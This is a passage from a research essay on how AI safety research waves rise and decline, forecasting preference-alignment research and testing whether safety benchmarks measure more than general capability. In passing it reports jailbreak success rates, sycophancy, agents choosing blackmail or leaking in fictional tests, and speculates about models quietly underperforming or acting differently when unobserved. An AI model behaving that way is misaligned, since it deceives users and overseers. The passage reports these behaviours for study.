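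This is a failure of preference training, because the model learned to produce what users approved of in the moment. Outsiders could not rerun the training to check OpenAI's explanation. But the explanation also counts slightly in favour of the method, because another reward signal had been restraining the same tendency. The outcome therefore depended on which preferences OpenAI collected and how much weight it gave them.

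### Measured reductions in harm

There is good evidence that preference training can reduce harmful output. When OpenAI's researchers asked InstructGPT to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, the model it was based on. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, it invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. During training, OpenAI had told the people comparing its outputs to put helpfulness to the user first, and the model had become better at doing what users asked.

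Later researchers made harmlessness a separate goal. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to about 2.5%. The starting model had little safety training, so the drop is close to the largest such a method could achieve. SafeDPO, one of the ICLR 2026 papers that Paper Notes summarises, gets a similar result without a reward model. Its model gave harmless answers 96.9% of the time on a related dataset and trained 25 times faster than with the earlier method.

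These improvements matter because most chatbot users are not trying to break the model. But they are averages over test prompts, and Carlini warned about the worst case. *JailNewsBench*, another paper in the same collection, tested whether attackers could get language models to write fake news in 22 languages. The attacks succeeded up to 86% of the time, and the models' defences were weaker in English and on American topics than for other regions.

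## The four curves compared, and what they forecast

Fairness, explainability, and security and safety all had their highest AI Index counts in 2025. Any decline in the older waves must therefore be in their share of papers, which the AI Index does not publish by topic. A rough substitute is to divide each count by the number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which Khanbayov and Kurban list by year.

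### The older waves on one scale

In 2019 the three conferences accepted 502, 767 and 1,428 papers, or 2,697 in total. The AI Index counted 89 explainability papers that year, and 89 ÷ 2,697 × 1,000 is 33. The same calculation for every topic and year gives:

| Year | Papers at the three conferences | Fairness, per 1,000 | Explainability, per 1,000 | Security and safety, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
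| 2019 | 2,697 | 21 | 33 | 60 |
| 2020 | 3,665 | 27 | 37 | 46 |
| 2021 | 4,371 | 34 | 43 | 49 |
| 2022 | 5,012 | 34 | 46 | 57 |
| 2023 | 6,656 | 32 | 59 | 41 |
| 2024 | 8,933 | 46 | 40 | 58 |
| 2025 | 12,391 | 37 | 33 | 52 |

These figures are indices that overstate the true shares, because the AI Index also counts papers from AAAI, FAccT and AIES, which are missing from the divisor. For all responsible-AI papers in 2025, this method gives 123 per 1,000, while the percentages that Stanford HAI reports for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS imply about 78 per 1,000 at those three conferences. The trends are still informative if the other conferences grow at a similar rate.

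All three indices fell between 2024 and 2025, by 11% to 18%. Three different topics are unlikely to have become less popular in the same year, and part of the drop comes from the method. The three general conferences grew by 39% that year, while FAccT grew by about 25%. By Stanford HAI's percentages, the actual share of responsible-AI papers at the three general conferences fell from 8.4% to 7.8%, about half as steeply as the index. The AI Index's new language-model filter may explain some of the rest, so the 2025 drop is not good evidence that fairness research has begun to decline.

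Explainability has been declining for longer. Its index rose from 33 to 59 and then fell back to 33, but the peak depends on the suspiciously high NeurIPS count for 2023. Replacing that count with the midpoint of its neighbours, as before, lowers the 2023 index to 44. The peak is then 46 in 2022, and the index falls 29% from there to 2025. Reuel's figures cover only NeurIPS, so they allow a check using a true share of papers. Explainability made up 2.7% of NeurIPS papers in 2019, 3.3% in 2022 and 2.1% in 2024.

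Of the three older waves, only explainability declined, and only in its share of papers at the main AI conferences. The number of explainability papers still grew there, and it grew much faster in applied journals. Fairness gained share over the whole period. Security and safety moved between 41 and 60 with no clear trend, and Carlini's list suggests that adversarial robustness, the narrower topic, roughly kept its share until 2025.

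### The waves by age

The waves began at different times, so comparing them by calendar year can mislead. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) traced the growth of two older waves, robustness and interpretability, on a map that groups papers by their citations. They used keywords to find 42 candidate groups, then read titles and abstracts to remove those that were mostly about something else. The eight remaining groups held 15,197 papers. The robustness groups had almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew faster from around 2017. Interpretability also grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s.

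| Wave | Founding paper | Surge | Highest index | Years from surge to highest index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 2013 | About 2017 | 2019 or 2024, for security and safety | 2 or 7 |
| Fairness | 2012 | About 2018 | 2024 | 6 |
| Explainability | 2016 | About 2017 | 2022 or 2023 | 5 or 6 |
| Preference alignment | 2017 | About 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |

Several of these dates are debatable. LIME is the usual starting point for explainability, but the most-cited paper in Toner and Acharya's interpretability groups is a 2014 study of what image classifiers detect at each layer. The AI Index data begin in 2019, so security and safety may have had a higher peak before then. Fairness could still pass its 2024 level.

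The older waves took five to seven years to go from surge to peak, leaving out the 2019 figure for security and safety because it is the first in the series. At that pace, preference alignment would peak between 2028 and 2030, later than the evidence from its own wave suggests.

The best available count of RLHF papers comes from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong essay. Its arXiv search found 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, a 71-fold increase. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together grew 2.8-fold over those years, so RLHF's share of machine-learning research must have risen sharply. The AI Index shows no comparable rise for the older waves, but it only began counting after they had surged.

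Adversarial robustness, a wave that began with a 2013 paper, still seems to account for about twice as many new papers as RLHF, the newest wave. The RLHF search found about 148 papers a month in 2025, while Carlini's list grew by 270 to 340 papers a month between July 2024 and September 2025. The counts are not strictly comparable, because Carlini selected papers by subject, whereas a search for RLHF can miss work on DPO and include papers that only mention RLHF in passing.

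Two totals four years apart cannot show whether growth had begun to slow. Khanbayov and Kurban list the ten topics that looked most likely to surge next, each of which had more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Reasoning, for example, rose from 47 papers to 216. None of the ten is about preferences or human feedback. Authors divide preference research among many keywords, which could have hidden some growth. Still, the list and the falling proportion of reinforcement-learning papers that mention RLHF together suggest that the fastest growth in preference research was over by 2025.

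### A projection that depends on the peak

The Gumbel curve gives another forecast, based on how quickly the share rose. On the curve that Singh and colleagues fitted, the share takes about 1.48 times as long to fall from its peak to half that height as it took to rise from half to the peak. Suppose that preference alignment was at half its peak share in 2023. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible for a topic that took off that year.

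If the share peaked in 2024, it climbed for one year and falls to half its peak in about a year and a half, around the end of 2025. If it peaked in 2025, the climb took two years and the fall takes three, until about 2028. Each extra year of growth delays the half-peak point by about two and a half years.

The table shows the share in each year as a percentage of its peak:

| Year | Peak in 2024 | Peak in 2025 | Peak in 2026 |
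|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2024 | 100% | 87% | 76% |
| 2025 | 70% | 100% | 94% |
| 2026 | 33% | 90% | 100% |
| 2027 | 13% | 70% | 95% |
| 2028 | 5% | 49% | 84% |

By 2028 preference alignment could be almost gone from the conferences or close to its highest share, depending on whether it peaks two years earlier or later. Someone with perfect data at the end of 2025 could rule out a 2024 peak, because the share would already have fallen by 30% if it had peaked then. But they could not tell a 2025 peak from a 2026 one, since the share would have risen in 2025 either way. A year later, they would have to distinguish a 10% fall from a 6% rise. Real data are much noisier, as the explainability count at NeurIPS shows.

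Paper counts would make the peak even harder to see. In the 2024 scenario, the share falls by 30% in 2025 while the three conferences grow by 39%, so the number of preference papers would fall by only about 3%. That would look like a flat year. Under Singh and colleagues' rule that a peak must be at least three years old, nobody could fit a 2025 peak until the 2028 papers were available.

Explainability provides a rough test of the curve. With the 2023 figure smoothed, its index rose from 33 in 2019 to a peak of 46 in 2022. A Gumbel curve through those two points has a width of about four years and predicts an index of about 37 for 2025. The actual index was 33, so the decline was somewhat faster than predicted, though the new filter may explain part of the difference. With the original 2023 figure, the peak is 59 and the 2025 prediction is 54, which is far too high. One doubtful count at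 one conference therefore changes the forecast by 17 points. Preference alignment doesn't yet have a reliable yearly series to fit.

### How earlier forecasts did

Published forecasts of AI research topics are rare, and most are too vague to score precisely. Eger, Li and colleagues (2019) made a forecast by extrapolation. They collected about 17,200 papers from 2017 and 2018 on machine learning and language processing, and compared each paper's citations with those of papers posted within ten days of it. One of the researchers then sorted the top 100 papers in each field by topic, by hand. Reinforcement learning and adversarial methods led in machine learning, and text generation led in language processing. The researchers predicted that all three would remain leading topics in the short and medium term.

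They were mostly right. Reinforcement learning was the most common topic at Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences until large language models overtook it in 2024, and those models are themselves text generators. The adversarial part of the forecast was less accurate. "Robustness" ranks seventh among the twenty most popular topics, but entirely because of its size; it scored zero for recent growth.

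Extrapolation did not predict the next wave, preference alignment, even though Eger and colleagues had considered one of its main components, reinforcement learning. They noticed that only 5% of the top language papers used it and wondered whether it was poorly suited to language. That same year, OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to language models.

Forecasting by historical analogy worked worse. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) argued that a different technique had dominated AI in each decade, from early neural networks in the 1950s and 1960s to support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end. Almost eight years later, the fastest-rising large topics are language models and diffusion models,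 both of which use deep learning. A forecast from three older waves rests on fewer cases than Hao's pattern, which covered six decades.

The forecasting website Metaculus has asked a series of questions that are easier to score. In *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published*, 84 people forecast how many such papers would appear on arXiv over six months. A later question covered two years, and two more cover 2021 to 2026 and the ten years to February 2031.

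| Period | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to June 2021 | 287 | 260 |
| February 2021 to February 2023 | 1,464 | 1,211 |
| 2021 to 2026 | 7,121 | Due on 31 December 2026 |
| February 2021 to February 2031 | About 14,500 | Due in February 2031 |

The first forecast was 10% too high and the second 21% too high, although the actual figure for the second fell just inside the forecasters' middle 50% range. Both are respectable forecasts for a fast-growing topic, but they are weak evidence of a general tendency to overestimate because the two periods overlap.

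The longer forecasts imply that growth will slow. If about 1,200 of the 7,121 papers appeared in the first two years, forecasters expected nearly 1,500 a year from 2023 to 2026. The longer forecast of 14,500 papers implies about 1,800 a year from 2027 to early 2031. If output grows by only about 20% in four years, its share of machine learning will almost certainly fall. However, different groups answered the two questions, and both questions closed in early 2025, before the latest jump in conference submissions.

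Khanbayov and Kurban forecast that work on reasoning could reach at least 500 papers a year by 2026 or 2027, up from 216 in 2025. If the five conferences keep growing by 30% a year, reaching 500 in 2027 would require the topic's share of papers to rise only from 1.1% to 1.5%. The forecast could therefore come true without reasoning taking much attention away from preference alignment.

### Where the analogy is weak

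Three waves are far too few to establish how often waves decline. One of the three lost share, and even if they were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of decline would run from about 1% to 91%. They are not independent, because they share conferences, many researchers and the errors in the AI Index, and the arrival of language models affected all three at once.

Khanbayov and Kurban name four other machine-learning topics that were growing quickly in 2022 and then slowed. The five conferences grew 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025. Federated learning and causal inference never exceeded 2.5 times their 2022 counts, so their share had risen by at most about 10% by 2025. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar examples from different ones, reached at most 2.1 times its earlier count.

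The fourth topic is offline reinforcement learning, which resembles DPO in learning from a fixed set of data. Its count reached at most 1.6 times the 2022 level, and by 2025 its share had fallen by almost 30%. These cases make a plateau or a gradual decline seem more likely than a collapse. But Khanbayov and Kurban chose them as examples of topics that had slowed, so the cases don't show how common slowing is.

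Preference alignment also has a more direct commercial use than the older waves did, so companies will probably keep paying for such work even if academics lose interest. This is a stronger reason to expect the method to survive than to expect continued papers about it. Neural machine translation also has obvious commercial uses, yet the number of ACL papers on it peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022, while the conference has grown rapidly. Its share of ACL papers fell from 4.4% in 2019 to at most 1.4% in 2025.

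A stronger reason to doubt that preference alignment will fade as slowly as the older waves is that its successor arrived early. RLVR took off in 2025, only about three years after InstructGPT. The older waves also had successors, but those often kept the old names. Researchers who moved from altered photographs to jailbreaks still called their work adversarial, and those who moved from saliency maps to circuits still called theirs interpretability. The name RLVR refers to neither preferences nor human feedback. Whether such a move prolongs a wave's curve or shortens it can therefore depend on whether researchers keep the old name.

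When the preference wave appears to begin depends just as much on what the work is called. Toner and Acharya's third area was reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be as well as how to achieve it. Subtracting the robustness and interpretability groups from their total leaves about 4,000 papers in the reward-learning groups, all from before ChatGPT. Not all of these were about reward learning, but preference alignment clearly already had a substantial literature when it seemed to appear from nowhere.

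*A Genealogy of AI Safety* has a similar example. The last "reward modeling" event in its database dates from 2017, although the research continued as RLHF. The essay argues that research directions more often get absorbed or fade into the background than die. It also attributes the steep rise in RLHF papers to the method becoming standard practice. Absorption can still make a topic's name disappear during such a rise, because as a method becomes routine, more papers mention it somewhere in the text while fewer make it their subject.

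Grouping papers by citation would avoid some problems with names but create others. A major update to Toner and Acharya's map reorganised the papers before their study came out, and none of the eight groups kept its original form.

### What to look for in 2027 and 2028

The most useful test would track two shares from 2022 to 2028. One is the share of conference papers whose title or abstract is mainly about training on preferences, under any name. The other is the share of papers introducing a new language model that report using such training. Both should be counted the same way every year.

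| Outcome | Papers mainly about preference training | New models trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | Share is below 70% of its peak in 2027 and falls again in 2028 | Proportion also falls |
| Plateau | Share stays within about 15% of its 2025 level in both years | Proportion changes little |
| Absorption | Share falls as in a decline | Proportion stays high or rises |
| Revival | Share falls in 2026 or 2027, then rises clearly at two or more conferences | Proportion may stay steady or rise |

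The cut-offs are judgements, but they allow for noise and roughly match the projections. With a 2025 peak, the Gumbel curve puts the share at 70% of its maximum in 2027 and 49% in 2028. With a 2026 peak, the share is still at 95% of its maximum in 2027, which would look like a plateau for another year or two. A share below 20% in 2027 would be evidence for the 2024 peak.

Absorption looks the most likely of the four. Developers still use preference training while newer methods attract more of the attention, and both trends were visible by 2025. This forecast is based more on evidence from preference alignment itself than on the older curves. It would be wrong if developers started releasing leading models trained only with automatic checks, or if the share of papers mainly about preferences kept rising through 2028.

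A revival may be the hardest outcome to recognise because it could come under a new name. Work on rubrics or personalised reward models might grow without using the terms "RLHF" or "DPO". Reading a sample of those papers would show whether their methods still learn from people's judgements and build on the earlier preference research. If so, the count of preference-alignment papers should include them.

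The surge in submissions could distort all of these measures, especially if AI tools make preference experiments easier to produce than other research. Counting fairness and explainability papers at the same conferences would partly check for this. If all the topics lose share in the same year, as the three older ones appeared to in 2025, the most likely cause is a change in the conferences or the counting method. A fall in preference alignment's share alone would be much better evidence that researchers had moved to other topics.

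## What happens to safety relevance as a wave matures

Forecasts of paper counts leave open whether the papers will make AI systems any safer. A wave can keep growing after its problem has stopped mattering, or shrink because its method works so well that nobody needs to write about it. Three tests come closer to measuring safety relevance:

- Importance: does the problem that researchers study still represent a failure that matters?
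- Transfer: do the results carry over to current systems?
- Independence: does the benchmark measure something that general capability does not already deliver?

### Importance and transfer

Robustness researchers questioned the importance of their own problem early on. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped start the wave with his one-step attack. The group wanted researchers to specify what a plausible attacker wants and can do. An attacker who can swap a whole image, for instance, has little reason to adjust its pixels invisibly.

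The problem persists in some areas. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) covers software that detects intrusions in network traffic. Researchers often attack such software using the model's gradients, which a real intruder normally cannot see. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who noted that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade detection in a real intrusion. This is only weak evidence that intruders don't use them, since intruders don't publish their methods, but they also have easier options, such as simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

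A failure's importance also depends on how often it happens and how bad it is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. The paper suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on a kind of request by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.9% were for sexual content. By this formula, the model would wrongly answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 requests and a sexual one about once in 110. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match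 its formula. A single bad answer about self-harm could do far more damage, though, so frequency alone can't determine which failure matters more.

No one seems to have measured transfer directly for safety papers, but *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) did so for papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model available at the time of each test. On an index where GPT-5 scores 150, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

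Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Researchers who report dates may choose models more carefully, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two figures. Much academic preference research probably has this gap too, because university groups work with small public models. A test on an old model can still reveal a lasting flaw in a method, but someone has to repeat it on a newer model to find out whether the flaw persists.

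Explainability results also have to transfer to the people who read the explanations. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Smith and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability or interpretability. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, included a study with people. Some of the others, such as mathematical papers or debugging tools, didn't need one, and the keyword search may have missed some studies. But a field meant to help people understand models should have far more than 128 such studies.

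### Comparing safety scores with general capability

A safety benchmark can be nearly redundant if more capable models do better on it without any specific safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models for this in *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The models, such as Llama 3, are now long out of date, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest.

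The researchers collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total on which the models differ most. If B_ij is model i's rescaled score on test j and w_j is the weight of that test, the model's capability score is

c_i = Σ_j w_j · B_ij.

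This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with a higher rank always meaning safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ_i d_i² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. A correlation near zero means that capability says little about safety, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

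| Wave | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench | Conversations graded by a language model | 78.7% |
| Preference alignment | Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 62.1% |
| Robustness | ANLI | Language questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Robustness | AdvGLUE | Text with typos, swapped words and other changes | 65.5% |
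| Robustness | GCG | Jailbreaks found by automatic search | −28.4% |
| Robustness | ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that confuse classifiers | 97.9% |
| Robustness | PGD | Small pixel changes found by automatic search | −41.8% |
| Fairness | BBQ, ambiguous | Questions that the text does not answer | −37.3% |
| Fairness | BBQ, disambiguated | Questions that the text does answer | 76.8% |
| Fairness | CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
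| Fairness | Discrim-Eval | Decisions about people from different groups | 33.2% |

For the two image benchmarks, Ren and colleagues used separate sets of image classifiers and took ordinary accuracy as the measure of capability.

The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench correlated more strongly with general capability than those tests typically did with each other. Among the robustness benchmarks, the older text tests and the confusing photographs correlated with capability, but attacks that search for a model's weaknesses did not. The main bias benchmarks were also fairly independent of capability. Ren and colleagues left out explainability because it had no well-established benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated strongly with capability.

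### Objections and later evidence

These correlations are less precise than they look. If the 26 models were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 90% for MT-Bench and from −13% to 61% for CrowS-Pairs. The true uncertainty is larger because several models came from the same developers. MT-Bench is clearly related to capability, and CrowS-Pairs may be too.

A correlation also depends on which models are tested, not just on the benchmark. Newer models tend to have had both more computing power and more safety training, so benchmark scores could rise with capability only because developers increased both at once. Anyone who wanted a lower correlation could add models with unusually heavy safety training. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the same work, accepts that the correlations can change and gives the example of TruthfulQA, a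 test of common misconceptions, which followed capability less closely among weaker models.

Another objection is that the method compares models, while safety researchers often want to compare training techniques. They can apply a technique to one model and measure the change, as Safe RLHF did with harmful answers. A correlation across different models doesn't count against such a result. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to become less careful about what they measure. Researchers studying blurred and noisy images first proposed measures that controlled for a model's general ability, but later work increasingly used measures that did not.

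Both points are right, but they concern different uses of a benchmark. A controlled experiment can show that a preference method reduces harm, while a higher score on a company's next model may show only that the model is more capable. A high correlation with capability may mean that capability will solve the underlying problem or that the benchmark leaves out the difficult cases, so it doesn't make the problem unimportant.

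In the largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. The results support the general worry, but the details are more complicated. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks for bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour agreed more closely with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same concept. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

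The bias benchmark BBQ illustrates the problem. One question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, a difference of 0.15 in correlation (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

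Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, also tended to rank models alike even when their subjects differed. Some apparent differences between safety and capability may therefore come from the test format. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks does not prove that they are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

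Independence from capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would be independent too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare the benchmarks that had seemed independent of capability. Three jailbreak tests agreed closely, but many of the other benchmarks were only weakly related to one another. These may measure different aspects of safety, or some may measure mostly noise.

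Results for AI agents show that the correlation between safety and capability scores can depend heavily on which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of its benchmarks, R-Judge, has a model read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. The ability to recognise safe records correlated at 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20 models. R-Judge's headline score had a more basic flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

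Other results on agents suggest that greater capability does not make them safer and can make some failures worse. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend towards dangerous behaviour when they act as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were better at practical tasks but more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour. Ren and colleagues had already found a similar negative correlation for sycophancy, at −66.8%. These failures remain good subjects for safety research because greater capability alone is unlikely to fix them.

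### Four paths

A maturing wave's safety relevance can change in several ways, and parts of the same wave can go in different directions.

**The problem narrows to a convenient benchmark.** Bao and colleagues point out that preference datasets filter out examples people disagreed on. This makes the remaining labels more consistent but removes cases where values conflict, which are among the hardest for alignment. Research on attacks against image systems has broadened instead. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) describes a move from attackers who can see inside a model to attackers who can't, and from image classifiers to systems that combine several kinds of input. Both changes brought the research closer to products in use.

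**The label becomes too broad to be informative.** Scalable oversight, which grew out of preference training, studies how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use the term for giving feedback on each step of a solution and for improving mathematics scores. OpenAI's use of "safety" has broadened too. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that in 2019 the word mostly referred to technical tests when it appeared on the company's website. By 2023 and 2024 it appeared about five times as often and also covered risk, governance and committees. Fairness has kept a steadier place within the broad label of ethics. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of AI safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, fairness remained near 40% of the ethics papers.

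**The method becomes ordinary product engineering.** Ren and colleagues listed Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark in 2024. A year later, *PropensityBench* used its scores to measure general capability. Matching people's preferences had become a measure of product quality. Preference training can still make a product safer, but another paper that raises its Arena score probably adds little to safety. Defences for network-intrusion detectors have not had the same success. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that most offer too little protection to justify their drawbacks.

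**The original concern returns under a new name.** Jailbreaks revived the worry behind altered photographs. The correlations support this comparison, since greater capability does not remove the weaknesses exposed by automatic searches for either damaging pixels or jailbreak text. The newer problem can also be harder. Rando and colleagues discuss attempts to build models that stay safe even after an attacker retrains them. Researchers studying image classifiers ignored such attacks because anyone who can retrain a classifier can easily ruin it. In contrast, concern about the confusing photographs in ImageNet-A did not need to be revived separately, because classifiers that were better at ordinary photographs were almost always better at these too.

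Nobody seems to have measured how common these paths are. No published study appears to compare early and late papers in any of the four waves by their stated motivation, the attackers they assume or the use of their results in practice. The nearest studies answer different questions:

- *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, drawn from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. It rated how far each paper used technical or social problems to justify its work, but it covered machine learning as a whole.
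- *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) sorted 85 papers by type over time. Most proposed methods or ways of thinking about alignment, but that doesn't reveal whether anyone used them.
- Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared the text of papers with work from the previous five years. In machine learning, the proportion of text that closely resembled recent work was about 2.8 times as high in 2025 as in 2015–2020. AI writing tools may explain much of the rise, and similar wording doesn't prove that the research is less useful.

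*Whose Safety?* follows safety research over time, but it compares topics rather than early and late work on the same topic. Interpretability and other attempts to understand models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and the study of threats together rose from 18% to 60%. Some years had fewer than 50 safety papers, so the early percentages may be unreliable. Researchers may have turned to more immediate dangers, or papers on attacking chatbots may be easier to produce.

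### The case for mature fields

The opposing view is that a field does most of its good after the excitement has passed. By then it has trained people who can spot a bad experiment, built tools that others can use, and given regulators something definite to require. New York, for example, began requiring bias audits more than a decade after *Fairness Through Awareness*, and test designers still check individual questions with a method that appeared only after the first wave of fairness research had ended.

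Shared tools and better testing are also good signs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, notes that several popular benchmarks needed substantial corrections after independent checks. It sees the new systems for running and checking such tests as evidence that the field is maturing. It also reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' weaknesses by substantially more than general improvements would predict. But research on language-model agents is only a few years old, so this is better evidence that criticism helps than that age does. Benchmarks still need that criticism, since *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them from leading conferences and found very few that were rigorous.

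The argument from maturity is weaker if it depends on researchers in newer waves learning from older ones. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 safety benchmarks, or 81%, tested only known risks in predetermined ways. Just five covered problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but safety tests usually ignored, such as models failing on data that differ from their training data. Robustness and fairness researchers have studied such problems for years, but few of their findings have reached safety benchmarks.

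Worst-case testing, perhaps the most useful lesson of the robustness wave, has also been slow to spread. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no worst-case evaluation in its samples of papers on RLHF and mechanistic interpretability. The samples were small. The study planned for at least 30 papers across four areas, or about 15 in these two if evenly divided. Finding none in 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, but even 18% would be low for research meant to prevent rare but serious failures.

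Mature fields probably serve safety better than young ones when courts, companies or regulators can act on the findings. But further papers in a mature field may be less valuable. A regulator may need one reliable way to audit a hiring tool, and the next hundred variants may not improve the audit. The benefits of maturity are a good reason to keep experts and maintain shared tools, but a weaker reason to keep increasing the number of papers.

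### Whether the concern has moved on from preference training

The preference alignment problem that Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to solve in 2017 is still clearly important. People still struggle to write down everything they want a system to do, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that learning from approval can go wrong in a widely used product.

The usual evaluations suit current systems less well. Bao and colleagues note that many evaluations score a single answer, so a model that asks for missing information can look less helpful than one that guesses confidently. Scoring a single answer was tolerable for a chatbot that answered short questions, but it is a poor test of an agent that works for hours, because the final answer may not reveal what the agent did along the way or whether it tried its best.

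Reinforcement learning on such tasks may create problems that preference comparisons were not designed to catch. For example, a model might learn to do quietly worse work on one kind of task than on another of equal difficulty. A person comparing two answers to the same task would be unlikely to notice, because the difference appears only between tasks.

Some of the concern has therefore moved from what people prefer in a single answer to how models behave during long tasks and later stages of training. Preference training is still relevant when it deals with cases that people cannot easily judge. Researchers could, for example, have people compare complete records of an agent's work, keep the cases on which they disagree, and test whether the trained model behaves the same way when nobody is likely to check. They would learn much more about safety from this than from another small gain on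 Chatbot Arena.
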